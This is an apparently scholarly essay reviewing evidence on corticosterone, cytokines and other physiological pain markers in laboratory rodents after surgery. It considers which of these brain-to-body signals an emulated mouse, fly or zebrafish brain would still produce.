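Many studies of pain after surgery measure corticosterone in droppings instead. The liver breaks the hormone down, and the products pass through the bile into the gut and out in the droppings, which researchers can collect without touching the animal. Each dropping contains hormone released over time, so the hourly pulses average out. Wilson and colleagues cite evidence that this method can detect up to 80% of a radioactively labelled dose of corticosterone.

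The disadvantage of measuring corticosterone in droppings is a delay of several hours. Durst, Arras and colleagues (2021), in *Lidocaine and bupivacaine as part of multimodal pain management*, expected levels in the droppings of mice to peak 6 to 10 hours after surgery. They sampled at 1, 3, 6 and 24 hours and found the highest levels at 6.

Droppings from the first hour after surgery should mostly reflect the time before it. But female mice on one combination of painkillers already had higher levels an hour after the operation than at the same time the day before. If the delay was about six hours, the operation can't have caused this rise. The rise may have been due to chance, or to the paracetamol these mice had been drinking since the previous evening.

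The concentration of hormone breakdown products in droppings can rise even when the animal hasn't released more hormone, because laboratories usually report the amount per gram. Suppose a mouse excretes 30 nanograms of these products a day in 1 gram of droppings. If it eats less after surgery and produces only half a gram, the same 30 nanograms will give a reading of 60 nanograms per gram. Opioids make the readings harder to interpret because they slow the gut and reduce appetite. Researchers can partly correct for these effects by collecting and weighing all the droppings and calculating the total amount excreted.

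Results also depend on which breakdown products the antibody in the chemical test binds, because very little corticosterone reaches the droppings intact. Durst and colleagues used a method designed for breakdown products, while Wilson and colleagues used a commercial kit made for corticosterone itself, so comparing their absolute figures makes little sense.

### Does surgery without painkillers raise the hormone?

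Answering this question directly requires an experiment that includes both animals that were operated on but given no painkillers and animals that had no operation. Only two of six surgical experiments from 2013 to 2024 included both groups.

*Comparative Effects of Vasectomy Surgery and Buprenorphine Treatment on Faecal Corticosterone Concentrations* (Wright-Williams, Flecknell and Roughan, 2013) reports a study of 48 male mice of two strains. Half had a vasectomy through a 1.5-centimetre cut in the abdomen, and half had only the anaesthetic. In each half, eight mice received salt solution, eight received a low dose of the opioid buprenorphine, and eight received five times that dose. The team collected droppings nine hours later and compared them with droppings from the same time the previous day.

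Corticosterone rose in every group, including the mice that had no surgery. It rose more in the operated mice, mainly because of one of the two strains, but that comparison pooled mice that got painkillers with mice that didn't. For the operated mice without painkillers, Wright-Williams and colleagues describe only a trend, because levels varied so much between animals. They excluded one mouse whose level before surgery was above 800 nanograms per gram, compared with an average of about 30.

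The team also filmed each mouse for six minutes about an hour after the operation and counted behaviours that suggest abdominal pain, such as writhing, pressing the belly to the floor and licking the wound. In one strain, untreated mice licked the wound 17 times on average, compared with 2.5 times in mice on the higher dose of buprenorphine. Overall, the higher dose reduced the pain score to about the level of mice that had no surgery, but it had no detectable effect on corticosterone. Corticosterone also showed no relationship with any of the behaviours.

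The difference in timing probably doesn't explain this. The hormone takes 6 to 10 hours to show up in droppings, so those collected nine hours after surgery reflect hormone released between about an hour before surgery and three hours after it, which includes the time of filming. But the move to the operating theatre, the anaesthetic and two unfamiliar filming cages also fell within that period, and could have raised the hormone enough to hide the effect of pain relief. In an earlier experiment by the same group, a high dose of the anti-inflammatory meloxicam did reduce corticosterone in the droppings of mice after vasectomy, so the marker can sometimes respond to a painkiller.

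Hestehave, Munro and colleagues (2017), in *Is there a reasonable excuse for not providing post-operative analgesia*, found even less. They cut two of the three main branches of the sciatic nerve in rats, an injury that makes the paw sensitive to light touch for weeks. Ten groups had the surgery, one given salt solution and nine given various painkillers, and two groups had no surgery. The team measured corticosterone in all the droppings from each cage over 24 hours, which evens out its daily rhythm. Levels in the operated groups did not differ significantly from those in rats with no surgery and little handling, except in one group on buprenorphine on the third day. With so many groups and days compared, that one difference may be due to chance.

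The operation may still have distressed the rats. In the group that received the strongest combination of painkillers, 9 of 17 rats became visibly unwell, and the researchers had to kill five of them because of severe abdominal inflammation, probably from bacteria leaking from the gut. An infection like that would normally cause a large release of corticosterone, yet this group's levels did not stand out either. The measurement was probably too crude. The rats lived in pairs, so each sample mixed droppings from two animals, which halved the number of data points. Hestehave and colleagues also report unexplained extreme values, and suggest that repeated handling and changes of bedding may have stressed all the rats.

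Wilson and colleagues gave one group salt solution after surgery but had no group without surgery. Corticosterone rose on the first day in all three groups, though the anaesthetic or the injections every eight hours could have caused this as easily as pain. The anti-inflammatory ketorolac made no clear difference.

### When every operated animal has a painkiller

Every operated animal in the other three experiments received a painkiller, as in the experiment by Leitner and colleagues, so the results can't show how unrelieved pain affects corticosterone.

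Durst and colleagues made a cut of up to a centimetre in the abdomen of male and female mice and gave them paracetamol, local anaesthetics or both. Corticosterone rose after the operation, but overall it rose about as much in mice that had the anaesthetic and paracetamol but no operation. The team's conclusion that all three treatments relieved the pain may be right, but the result would be the same if the operation hurt and corticosterone was too insensitive to show it. Mice that received both treatments had higher levels at several time points than mice that received only local anaesthetics, which is hard to explain if corticosterone measures pain. The team also had few samples at some time points because it relied on mice defecating in a box during another test.

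In *Administration of Tramadol or Buprenorphine via the drinking water for post-operative analgesia*, Jirkof, Durst and colleagues (2019) cut through the thigh bone of mice and fixed it with an external frame. Corticosterone in the droppings peaked at 24 hours, with no significant difference between the drugs. But the team had no droppings from 1, 6 or 12 hours, so the peak was the first measurement after surgery. If the hormone took 6 to 10 hours to appear in droppings, the 24-hour samples reflected hormone released 14 to 18 hours after the operation, by which time experimenters had handled the mice repeatedly. Levels also rose slightly in mice that had no operation, which Jirkof and colleagues attribute to handling.

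In the most recent of the six experiments, Munk, Philippi and colleagues implanted electrodes in the brains of mice (*Refining pain management in mice by comparing multimodal analgesia and NSAID monotherapy*, 2024). All the operated mice received the anti-inflammatory carprofen, and some also received a local anaesthetic, slow-release buprenorphine or both. The next day, three of the four operated groups given buprenorphine (counting males and females separately) had higher corticosterone than untreated mice, while none of the operated groups without it did. By the fourth day, corticosterone no longer differed between treatments.

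Munk and colleagues found corticosterone useful in combination with other measures. It was among the variables that accounted for most of the differences between animals, along with nest building and weight change. This suggests that it reflects some of the effects of an operation and its drugs on a mouse, though not necessarily pain.

### Why does buprenorphine raise corticosterone?

In the experiment by Wilson and colleagues, the rats given buprenorphine also had unusually high corticosterone. It kept rising on the second day, when it was falling in the other rats, and returned to normal only by the ninth day. Buprenorphine is a strong painkiller, so if corticosterone measured pain, these results would mean that the drug made the rats' pain worse.

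Wilson and colleagues propose this as one explanation. Opioids can sometimes increase sensitivity to pain, which would also explain why these rats had the most sensitive paws. The last dose came 64 hours after surgery, so the drug itself is unlikely to have kept the hormone high until the seventh day, but increased sensitivity or opioid withdrawal could have done so.

Another possibility is that opioids activate the HPA axis directly. Wilson and Munk cite earlier research in which opioids had this effect. But mice in Munk's study that received buprenorphine without surgery had no significant rise, so a direct effect can't be the whole explanation unless surgery somehow strengthens it. Hestehave and colleagues, however, cite an experiment in which buprenorphine mixed into nut paste reduced the rise in blood corticosterone after surgery.

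Changes in the gut might explain some of the disagreement. In the study by Munk and colleagues, the female mice with raised corticosterone also drank less on the day of surgery and lost more weight than untreated mice. If they ate less too, they would have produced fewer droppings, with more hormone per gram. The males fit this explanation less well, because the group with raised corticosterone did not lose significantly more weight. None of the six experiments measured the hormone in blood and droppings from the same animals, so they can't confirm or rule out this explanation.

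The vasectomy experiment is the most troubling case for someone trying to detect pain. The mice on the higher dose of buprenorphine behaved as though they hurt less, but no one could have told from the hormone readings alone that the drug had helped.

| Experiment | Animals and operation | Animals per group | Operated animals without painkillers? | Animals without surgery? | Corticosterone in droppings |
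|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wright-Williams and colleagues | Mice, vasectomy | 8 | Yes | Yes | Rose in all groups, more after surgery; no detectable benefit from buprenorphine |
| Wilson and colleagues | Rats, abdominal surgery | 7 or 8 | Yes | No | Rose in all groups; stayed high for longer with buprenorphine |
| Hestehave and colleagues | Rats, nerve injury | 12 to 30 | Yes | Yes | No difference, except in one buprenorphine group on one day |
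| Jirkof and colleagues | Mice, bone surgery | 8 operated, 4 in each control group | No | Yes | No difference between drugs; slight rise without surgery |
| Durst and colleagues | Mice, abdominal surgery | 10 of each sex | No | Yes | No overall difference between surgery and anaesthetic alone |
| Munk and colleagues | Mice, brain surgery | About 8 of each sex | No | Yes | Higher in three of four operated groups on buprenorphine |

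Two of the papers give inconsistent counts of their rats. Wilson and colleagues mention 18 rats in their abstract, but the groups in their methods add up to 23. Hestehave and colleagues give a total of 228 rats, but list groups that add up to 196.

### Arousal, energy and unpleasantness

The main difficulty is that corticosterone is not specific to unpleasant events, and better sampling would not change this. Corticosterone helps supply the body with fuel, partly by making the liver produce more glucose, so it rises when an animal is using more energy or is about to. This is one reason it peaks at dusk in mice, before they start looking for food.

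Animals seek out many of the events that raise corticosterone. It rises in male rats when they mate, sometimes as much as when they lose a fight. It also rises when rats run in a wheel, although rats will press a lever to get access to one. Corticosterone levels are therefore a rough guide to how aroused an animal is, or how much energy it needs, but not to whether it finds the experience good or bad.

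Mating and running raise corticosterone, but a mouse recovering from surgery is doing neither, so a high level probably means that something is wrong. This gives the marker some use in practice, but the cause may not be pain. Fasting also raises corticosterone, and mice often eat less after an operation. Inflammation, cold and fear of being handled raise it too.

The length of the response could also help, since corticosterone tends to return to normal faster after mating or exercise than after a defeat. A researcher would need frequent blood samples to measure this, because hormone levels in droppings don't distinguish a half-hour response from a two-hour one.

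Cortisol often rises during major surgery even when the patient is under general anaesthesia and feels nothing. Signals from the wound still reach the spinal cord and parts of the brain. Munk and colleagues write that even if drugs completely eliminated pain in mice, the injury would still activate the nociceptive system and, through it, the HPA axis. In such cases, a rise in stress hormones is a sign of nociception and tissue damage without felt pain.

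Chronic pain can also occur without raised corticosterone. The HPA axis often responds less to a stimulus that continues or repeats, and corticosterone suppresses its own release. In the rats that Wilson and colleagues gave salt solution, the hormone was close to normal by the third day, but on day 21 their paws were still more sensitive than before surgery. The rats with nerve injuries were also still sensitive to touch after four weeks, when their corticosterone did not differ from that of uninjured rats. These results show that a normal hormone level can't rule out a lasting change in how the nervous system processes harmful stimuli. They don't prove that the animals were in constant pain, because paw tests mainly measure nociception.

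People whose adrenal glands have failed can still feel pain, although they cannot produce a normal rise in cortisol. An emulated mouse's lack of corticosterone is therefore not evidence that the mouse is comfortable.

### Cytokines in the blood

The cytokines that researchers measure most often as signs of inflammation are interleukin-1 beta (IL-1β), interleukin-6 (IL-6) and tumour necrosis factor (TNF). Healthy animals have very little of these in their blood, so a rise is easier to recognise than a rise in corticosterone, which is always present at changing levels.

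When a surgeon cuts tissue, damaged cells release their contents, and nearby immune cells respond by making the cytokines IL-1β, TNF and IL-6. Most of the IL-1β and TNF stays near the wound, and a small operation may not change their blood levels. IL-6 is more likely to reach the bloodstream, where it rises over several hours and tends to rise further after larger operations. It is therefore the best of the three as a measure of how much tissue an operation has damaged.

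Infection has a much larger effect. After an injection of bacterial toxin, such as the one Lang and colleagues gave to mice, TNF in the blood typically peaks within one to two hours and soon falls. IL-1β and IL-6 peak later, and IL-6 stays high for longer. A researcher who takes a single sample after six hours could miss the TNF peak and conclude that there had been little response. Mice have so little blood that taking more samples is difficult, so many experiments kill a separate group of animals for each time point.

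Stress can also raise cytokines without any injury. Restraining a mouse in a tube can raise its blood IL-6 within an hour or two, partly because sympathetic nerves stimulate tissues that release it. Exercise also raises IL-6 because working muscles produce it. Severe stress, such as repeated electric shocks, can raise IL-1β in some organs and parts of the brain, but its effects on IL-1β and TNF in the blood are less consistent. IL-6 therefore has some of the same problems as corticosterone, including that it rises when an animal is caught.

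Cytokines track injury more closely than pain because immune cells react to damaged tissue whether or not any signal reaches the brain. If a local anaesthetic completely blocks the nerves from a wound, the animal feels no pain from it, but the wound still becomes inflamed. Opioids can also relieve pain without repairing the damage. A fall in cytokines after an anti-inflammatory drug is as ambiguous a sign of pain relief as a fall in heart rate.

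Pain can also occur without a rise in blood cytokines. A hard pinch hurts at once, hours before IL-6 could increase, and may leave no lasting damage. After a nerve injury, cytokines may increase in the nerve and spinal cord, where they contribute to long-lasting sensitivity, while blood levels stay normal. A blood test would then miss the inflammation.

High cytokine levels are better evidence that an animal feels ill. In experiments, small doses of bacterial toxin raise people's cytokine levels, and those people often report feeling unwell and low in mood. A mouse with very high IL-6 and TNF therefore deserves concern even if it has no wound.

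Inflammation alone can raise corticosterone, because IL-1β, IL-6 and TNF all stimulate the HPA axis. High cytokines and high corticosterone are therefore not independent signs of suffering. A mouse with high levels of both after surgery may be in pain, but it could have the same levels if a local anaesthetic had made its inflamed wound painless.

In an emulated mouse, inflammation would not even be connected with injury. An experimenter could imitate a wound by activating the simulated nerve fibres that normally respond to tissue damage, but there would be no damaged cells and no immune cells to release cytokines. Every measure of inflammation would therefore remain at zero, even if the model processed the signals as a severe injury.

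## Which parts of each signal would an emulated brain still produce?

An accurate emulation would still produce the signals that the brain sends to the organs, so the model could contain traces of the signals that control heart rate, corticosterone and temperature, even with no organs to respond. How complete each trace is depends on where that signal's pathway leaves the brain and how much of the nervous system the researchers scanned. A scan of the brain alone ends roughly where the spinal cord begins.

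### The heart

The brain slows the heart through the vagus nerve. The last neurons on this route within the brain are in two clusters in the medulla (the lowest part of the brainstem), the nucleus ambiguus and the dorsal motor nucleus. Their fibres run down the vagus to nerve cells on the heart. An emulation of the whole brain would include these neurons, so it would still produce this command up to the point where the fibres leave the brain.

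The sympathetic command, which speeds up the heart, would probably stop earlier. It travels from the medulla down the spinal cord, and the last central neurons lie in the cord, between the chest and the lower back, as *Treating heart failure by targeting the vagus nerve* describes. A scan of the brain alone would leave these neurons out. They can also drive the sympathetic nerves without a command from the brain. In people with a severed upper spinal cord, a full bladder can set off a burst of sympathetic activity below the injury and a dangerous rise in blood pressure. Activity in the medulla is therefore an incomplete guide to what the sympathetic nerves would do.

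This is unfortunate because Arras and colleagues saw a faster heartbeat after minor surgery. But a heart also speeds up when vagal activity falls, so the vagal neurons would show part of the change. They would show it quickly, because the parasympathetic system adjusts the heart from one beat to the next, while the sympathetic system takes seconds, according to *Molecularly defined circuits for cardiovascular and cardiopulmonary control*. The counterpart of heart rate variability might be preserved best, because the breathing rhythm behind much of it arises in the medulla and could partly persist without lungs.

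Finding the neurons that slow the heart may be harder than reproducing them. The nucleus ambiguus also controls muscles of the upper airways and oesophagus, and removing the brain cuts the fibres that would show which organ each neuron serves. *Molecular Disambiguation of Heart Rate Control by the Nucleus Ambiguus* identifies a genetically distinct group of these neurons in mice that connects to the nerve cells on the heart but not to the airways or oesophagus. Stimulating the group slowed the heart, and the same neurons became active when mice chose to dive underwater, which also slows it. A researcher could look for this group in an emulated mouse if the scan had recorded which genes each neuron uses. But nearly all current wiring maps come from electron microscopy, which captures very little molecular information, as Zanichelli and colleagues point out.

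Even perfect readings from these neurons would not give a heart rate. The heart generates its own beat and the nerves only adjust it, so a transplanted heart keeps beating after surgeons cut its nerves. The heart also has its own network of nerve cells, which *Cardiac Denervation and Reinnervation After Heart Transplantation* describes as the lowest level of a system that extends up to the cortex. An emulation could show that the brain was signalling for a faster heartbeat, but not whether the heart would have reached 520 or 650 beats a minute.

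### Corticosterone

An emulation could include the first step of the HPA axis, the CRH neurons in the paraventricular nucleus of the hypothalamus, but it would lack the pituitary and adrenal glands, which carry out the later steps. A researcher could measure how strongly the CRH neurons fired and, if the model represented peptides, how much CRH they would have released.

The brain's command to release stress hormones might keep a daily rhythm. Rats lose the daily rise and fall in corticosterone when researchers destroy the suprachiasmatic nucleus, the brain's main clock, according to *A hypothalamic circuit for circadian regulation of corticosterone secretion*. An emulated mouse brain would include this clock, so anyone reading its CRH neurons would probably need a separate baseline for each time of day, as with blood samples. The hourly hormone pulses should mostly disappear, because they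 depend on the delay between the pituitary and the adrenal gland.

The activity of CRH neurons seems a fair stand-in for the hormone over half an hour or so. Yue, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The acid-sensing ion channel 1a modulates anxiety- and depression-related behaviors*, used a drug to block the ion channel ASIC1a in the paraventricular nucleus of male mice. After a forced swim, these mice had less ACTH and corticosterone in their blood than mice given an inactive fluid. The drug may have affected other neurons in the nucleus, but reducing the channel in the CRH neurons alone also lowered HPA activity.

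Stimulating the brain's command to release stress hormone for several weeks may not raise the hormone level. In *Chemogenetic activation of PVN CRH neurons disrupts the estrous cycle*, researchers gave the CRH neurons of female mice, which send this command, an artificial receptor, then activated it for 21 days with a drug in the drinking water. Resting corticosterone averaged 78 nanograms per millilitre in six treated mice and 65 in five controls, a small difference given how much individual mice varied. The treated mice also had a smaller hormone response to stress, averaging 135 fifteen minutes into a period of restraint, compared with 200 in the controls.

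The pituitary or adrenal glands may have become less responsive, or the neurons may have stopped reacting to the drug. Blood samples can't distinguish these explanations. Either way, no fixed formula could convert CRH activity into a corticosterone level, so limits based on corticosterone would not carry over to an emulation.

### Temperature

The preoptic area, at the front of the hypothalamus, receives signals about the temperature of the skin and the body's core. When a mouse is cold, changes in the preoptic area reduce the inhibition of neurons in another part of the hypothalamus, and these excite the raphe pallidus, a narrow cluster of neurons in the medulla. The raphe pallidus drives sympathetic neurons in the spinal cord, some of which narrow blood vessels in the skin while others activate brown fat, a tissue that burns fuel to produce heat. *Physiological and Behavioral Mechanisms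 of Thermoregulation in Mammals* describes both pathways. A brain-only emulation would contain the route as far as the raphe pallidus.

Fear warms rodents through the lower part of this route. Foot shocks, restraint and a move to a dirty cage all have this effect, which depends on the raphe pallidus but not, according to *Centrally Projecting Edinger-Westphal Nucleus in the Control of Sympathetic Outflow*, on prostaglandins, the molecules that start a fever. In a fever, immune signals cause cells in the brain's blood vessels to make prostaglandins, which act on the preoptic area. An emulation without immune cells or blood vessels could issue the stress command but could not develop a fever by itself. Infection therefore could not explain activity in an emulated mouse's raphe pallidus, though cold still could if the model received temperature signals.

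Reading the command would require knowing which neurons increase heating and which reduce it. Earlier studies suggested that warm-sensing neurons in the preoptic area directly inhibit the raphe pallidus. According to *Central circuits in control of energy expenditure*, more recent data point to a mainly excitatory connection. To reduce heating, this connection would have to act through inhibitory neurons in or around the raphe pallidus, some of which may send fibres to the spinal cord. If so, a rise in total raphe pallidus activity could accompany either heating or cooling.

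The raphe pallidus also affects the heart. *Activation of orexin-A (hypocretin-1) receptors in the Raphe Pallidus* describes earlier work in which inhibiting this region in rats kept in the cold caused a profound fall in body temperature and slowed their hearts considerably. The commands for temperature and heart rate therefore overlap, so agreement between them would be weaker evidence of pain than agreement between independent signs.

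The drop in temperature that accompanies shock has no clear counterpart in an emulation, which has no circulation to fail.

### Feeding and weight

An emulated mouse with a virtual mouth could visibly refuse food. The neurons that move the jaw and tongue lie in the brainstem, so a brain scan would include them but not the spinal neurons that move the legs.

Two groups of neurons further upstream are especially relevant. In the parabrachial nucleus, a relay in the upper brainstem, neurons that make a peptide called CGRP respond to harmful or sickening events and suppress feeding. In the hypothalamus, AgRP neurons are active when a mouse has gone without food, and they make it search for food and eat. Their activity drops within seconds when the mouse finds food, before it has absorbed anything, but in a living animal the drop lasts only if nutrients then reach the gut.

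Swallowing a virtual food pellet could activate an emulated mouse's taste neurons and briefly quiet its hunger neurons, but no stomach would stretch and no blood sugar would rise. Steady eating might mean that the mouse is comfortable, or that no meal ever satisfies it. If it refused food, it might be in pain, or the engineers might have fixed its inputs at values that mimic a full stomach.

Weight loss could not occur at all, because it is the result of an energy budget. Ignoring water and the contents of the gut, the change in an animal's weight over a day is

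Δ*W* = (*E*ᵢₙ − *E*ₒᵤₜ) / *ρ*

where *E*ᵢₙ is the energy the animal absorbs from food, *E*ₒᵤₜ is the energy it uses and *ρ* is the energy stored in each gram of tissue. Suppose a mouse in pain absorbs 5 kilocalories, uses 12 and breaks down tissue containing 7 kilocalories per gram. Its weight changes by (5 − 12)/7, a loss of 1 gram.

A brain-only emulation has no value for any term in this equation. Its neurons do not burn glucose, and the computer's electricity use does not depend on whether the mouse has eaten. An emulated mouse could refuse every pellet for a month without becoming thin or weak. Refusing food could still suggest that something was wrong, but nobody could weigh the mouse to confirm this or to estimate how long the problem had lasted.

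### Cytokines

Damaged tissue can release cytokines without a command from the brain, so an emulation would have no outgoing signal that starts the response. The brain can adjust the response through corticosterone and through sympathetic nerves to the spleen and other immune organs. An emulation might reproduce these commands, but researchers could not tell from them how much inflammation an injury would have caused.

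A sufficiently detailed model could include the brain's own immune cells, which also make cytokines. Zanichelli and colleagues rate emulations on a scale that includes non-neuronal cells only as a possible part of the highest grade for cell types, so an emulation could meet the minimal criteria without any cells that can release cytokines.

### Where each pathway ends

The table is for an accurate emulation of a mouse's brain without the spinal cord. Adding the cord would extend the heart and temperature pathways by one step.

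| Marker | Last neural step present | Missing organ step | What could still be read | What is lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart rate | Vagal neurons in the medulla, and medulla neurons that drive the sympathetic cord | Nerve cells on the heart, pacemaker, heart muscle | Whether the brain commands a faster or slower beat | Beats per minute |
| Heart rate variability | Vagal neurons in the medulla | Same as for heart rate | Changes in vagal activity, including those that follow the breathing rhythm | SDNN |
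| Corticosterone | CRH neurons in the hypothalamus | Pituitary and adrenal glands | Strength and timing of the command | Hormone in blood and droppings, most hourly pulses |
| Temperature | Raphe pallidus in the medulla | Brown fat, skin vessels, muscles that shiver | Command to make or keep heat | Body temperature, fever, cooling in shock |
| Food intake | Jaw and tongue neurons in the brainstem, with CGRP and hunger neurons upstream | Mouth, gut, liver | Drive to eat, and eating itself if the mouse has a virtual mouth | Nutrients and fullness |
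| Body weight | None of its own | Fat, muscle and the use of energy | Only the commands for feeding and heat | The whole marker |
| Cytokines | Only neurons that adjust immune responses | Damaged tissue, immune cells, blood | Command to the spleen and other immune organs | The whole marker |

### Recordings of CRH neurons

These commands would be of little use if the neurons did not respond when an animal was hurt or frightened. Researchers have tested this in living mice with fibre photometry. They make a chosen type of neuron produce a protein that glows more brightly when calcium enters the cell, as it does when the neuron fires. A thin optical fibre in the brain collects the light from many of these neurons at once while the mouse moves around. Researchers report the change in brightness relative to a baseline:

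Δ*F*/*F* = (*F* − *F*₀) / *F*₀

If the brightness rises from 200 units to 260, Δ*F*/*F* is 60/200, or 30%. Brightness is not proportional to firing rate, so the neurons did not necessarily fire 30% more often.

*Rapid, biphasic CRF neuronal responses encode positive and negative valence* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2019) has the broadest set of recordings (CRF is another name for CRH). The signal rose immediately when an object passed over a mouse's head (seven mice) or when a dark disk expanded above it like the shadow of a bird (six mice). It did not rise when the disk expanded to the side or below, so seeing movement was not enough to trigger it. It also surged in females when another mouse attacked them. Five control mice made a protein whose glow does not depend on calcium, and their signal stayed flat during a forced swim, so the animals' movements are unlikely to have caused the rises.

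Food had the opposite effect. The signal began to fall within a second of exposure to something attractive, and in 11 mice it fell as they investigated and ate chow or peanut butter. Kim and colleagues also used light to control the neurons. Mice came to avoid a place where the light had activated their CRH neurons and to prefer one where it had inhibited them. Inhibiting the neurons also prevented mice from learning to avoid a place paired with lithium chloride, a salt that makes them ill.

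These results suggest that the command may be a better guide than corticosterone to whether an experience is good or bad. The hormone rises too slowly to follow such changes. A harder test would be to record the neurons during mating or wheel running, which also raise corticosterone.

However, CRH neurons also respond when nothing obviously bad is happening. In *Hypothalamic CRH neurons represent physiological memory of positive and negative experience*, researchers put mice in an unfamiliar place with no threat or food, and the neurons' activity rose and stayed high for as long as the mice were there. Handling alone also raised activity, but it returned to baseline once the mice were back in their home cage. High CRH activity in an emulated mouse might therefore only reflect an unfamiliar virtual room. This does not refute the interpretation by Kim and colleagues, because unfamiliar places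 may be mildly frightening to mice.

Other recordings involve pain more directly. *Propofol Alleviates Anxiety‐Like Behaviors Associated with Pain* compares seven mice injected in the paw with an inflammatory substance to seven injected with salt solution. The inflammatory injection made CRH neurons overactive, and propofol reduced this overactivity. But propofol is an anaesthetic, so the reduction could reflect sedation as well as relief.

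Bian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PVNCRF Neurons Regulate Migraine‐Like Allodynia by Activating CRFR2*, gave mice nitroglycerin, which causes headaches in people with migraine. A single injection produced a sustained rise in CRH activity in both males and females. After five injections over nine days, the skin around the animals' eyes had become unusually sensitive, and their CRH neurons responded quickly to the normally harmless touch of a 0.07-gram filament.

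Silencing the CRH neurons reduced this sensitivity, and activating them produced it in mice that had not been given nitroglycerin. Bian and colleagues traced the effect to fibres running from the CRH neurons to a part of the brainstem that processes pain signals from the face. This branch needs no pituitary or adrenal gland, so an accurate emulation would preserve all of it. An emulation without CRH neurons would lack the command to the glands and might also process harmful stimuli differently. The experiment measured only sensitivity, so it doesn't show how much the neurons add to suffering.

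### Recordings of CGRP neurons

In *Encoding of danger by parabrachial CGRP neurons* (2018), Campos, Bowen and colleagues recorded individual neurons, which fibre photometry cannot do. Most of the CGRP neurons responded to electric shock, heat, itch and a bacterial toxin that makes mice ill. The neurons also responded to a tone that the mice had learned to associate with shocks. Silencing the neurons reduced the mice's learned fear and made them less wary of new foods.

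The same neurons became less active while mice ate and more active when they were full. Fullness is not an injury, so activity in these neurons is not a specific sign of pain. The review *The Parabrachial Nucleus* (2018) describes them as a general alarm, and more recent work fits this description. *A top-down insular cortex circuit crucial for non-nociceptive fear learning* (2025) reports that CGRP neurons responded to an expanding shadow and to a tone that mice had learned to fear, but not to a non-threatening flickering image. In *Parabrachial CGRP neurons modulate active defensive behavior under a naturalistic threat* (2025), Pyeon, Cho and colleagues used a predator-like robot and found that the neurons also influence active defence, such as fleeing.

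Parabrachial CGRP neurons respond to shadows as well as burns, but they are still useful for detecting distress, since distress includes fear. However, how long they stay active may depend on sex. In *Sex differences in the role of parabrachial in nociception and pain*, researchers caused lasting inflammation in mice. The activity of CGRP neurons stayed high for an average of 21 days in males but did not increase in females. If the females were in similar pain, an observer who monitored only these neurons would miss such pain in an emulated female.

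A single total of activity across all CGRP neurons could also be misleading, because their fibres go to several regions with different functions. Bowen, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Dissociable control of unconditioned responses and associative fear learning*, found that some of these connections contribute to immediate reactions to a threat, while others help the animal learn to fear it. In an emulation, a researcher could measure each connection separately.

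The peptide CGRP itself may not matter much. In *Calcitonin gene related peptide α is dispensable for many danger-related motivational responses*, Zajdel, Sköld and colleagues (2021) found that mice lacking the main form of CGRP in the brain reacted to danger much as normal mice do. The neurons presumably rely on other signals, such as the fast transmitter glutamate. An emulation that left out CGRP, as the minimal criteria allow, might therefore still reproduce the alarm. Leaving out CRH would be riskier, because Bian and colleagues found that blocking one of its receptors in the brainstem relieved the mice's sensitivity.

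All these mice had bodies, so the recordings don't show how CRH or CGRP neurons would behave without bodily feedback.

### Flies and zebrafish

The first full emulations will probably be of a fruit fly or a larval zebrafish, and the table would look different for each.

A fly has no HPA axis and makes neither corticosterone nor cortisol, so the row for those hormones would disappear. Flies do have hormones that respond to hunger and stress, including a peptide related to CRH. Neurons in the brain release some of these directly into the fluid that serves as a fly's blood, without a separate gland. An emulation could therefore include the release of these hormones and would lack only the fluid and the tissues that respond. However, no fly hormone is as widely accepted a sign of distress as corticosterone.

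An observer would learn little from a fly's temperature, because its body is about as warm as its surroundings. The nearest equivalent to a heating command is a decision to walk somewhere warmer. A fly's heart is a muscular tube that beats by itself, with some adjustment by nerves, and its rate is not an established sign of pain. Flies lose weight when they starve, but an emulated fly, like an emulated mouse, would need an energy budget to do so. Flies' immune cells release molecules similar to cytokines, but these cells are also outside the nervous system.

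A fly emulation could reproduce more of the path that outgoing commands take than a mouse emulation based only on a brain scan. Zanichelli and colleagues list a map of one male fly that covers the brain and the nerve cord, so a model built from it could include the last central neurons before the muscles.

The larval zebrafish has a stress hormone system similar to the mouse's. Its hypothalamus contains CRH neurons, its pituitary releases ACTH, and cells near the kidney respond by making cortisol. Fibres from the zebrafish hypothalamus grow directly into the pituitary, so an emulation built from a scan that included the gland could follow the signal one step further than in a mouse, but it would still lack the cells that make cortisol.

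The other rows would change more. Fish take on the temperature of the water, so a larva has no brown fat to activate. It lives on its yolk for about the first five days, so not eating during that time is not evidence of pain. The larva is transparent, so a researcher can count its heartbeats under a microscope. Cortisol is harder to measure because a larva is too small to draw blood from. Laboratories usually grind up a group of larvae and measure the hormone in the mixture, which kills the animals and hides any differences between them. In an emulation, a researcher could repeatedly read the activity of one larva's CRH neurons without harming it.

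## What reaches the brain when no body is simulated?

An emulated mouse brain without a body would receive no hormones from fat or the adrenal glands and no nerve signals from the heart. In a living animal, losing one of these signals usually means that something is badly wrong. A mouse with almost no leptin, a hormone that fat cells make, is probably starving, and a mouse whose arterial pressure sensors stop firing has probably lost a lot of blood. The brain responds to both as emergencies, and an accurate emulation would presumably do the same. Leaving out the body could therefore alter the commands to the heart and glands that an observer would check for signs of distress.

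### How bodily signals enter

Signals from the body reach the brain by four main routes:

- The vagus and glossopharyngeal nerves run to the medulla from the heart, arteries, lungs and gut.
- Other sensory fibres from the organs enter the spinal cord. They carry much of the pain from the gut, bladder and heart.
- Some hormones cross from the blood into the brain. Corticosterone dissolves in fat and crosses easily, whereas leptin is a protein and depends largely on transport across the vessel walls.
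- A few small regions lack most of the blood-brain barrier, the tightly sealed vessel walls that keep many substances out of the brain. One is the area postrema in the medulla, where toxins in the blood can trigger nausea.

A brain scan would capture the endings of the vagal fibres, so engineers could feed a signal into them. They could also feed signals into the fibres that come up from the spinal cord, but without the cord they would have to work out what signals it would have sent. To simulate a hormone's effect on the brain, the model needs receptors on the right neurons and a value for the hormone's concentration around them.

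A wrong value for leptin could disturb more than feeding, because leptin receptors are widespread. *Turn it off and on again*, a review of torpor, lists them in several parts of the hypothalamus, including the preoptic area, which helps control temperature, and the nucleus that contains the CRH neurons. It also lists them in the nucleus of the solitary tract, the part of the medulla where most vagal fibres end.

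### Mice without leptin

Fat cells release leptin roughly in proportion to the amount of fat in the body. Mice of the *ob/ob* strain cannot make leptin and become severely obese. *Hypothalamic obesity* recounts how the researcher Coleman surgically joined the circulations of obese mice and showed that *ob/ob* mice lacked a substance in their blood. Jeff Friedman and colleagues identified the substance as leptin in 1994.

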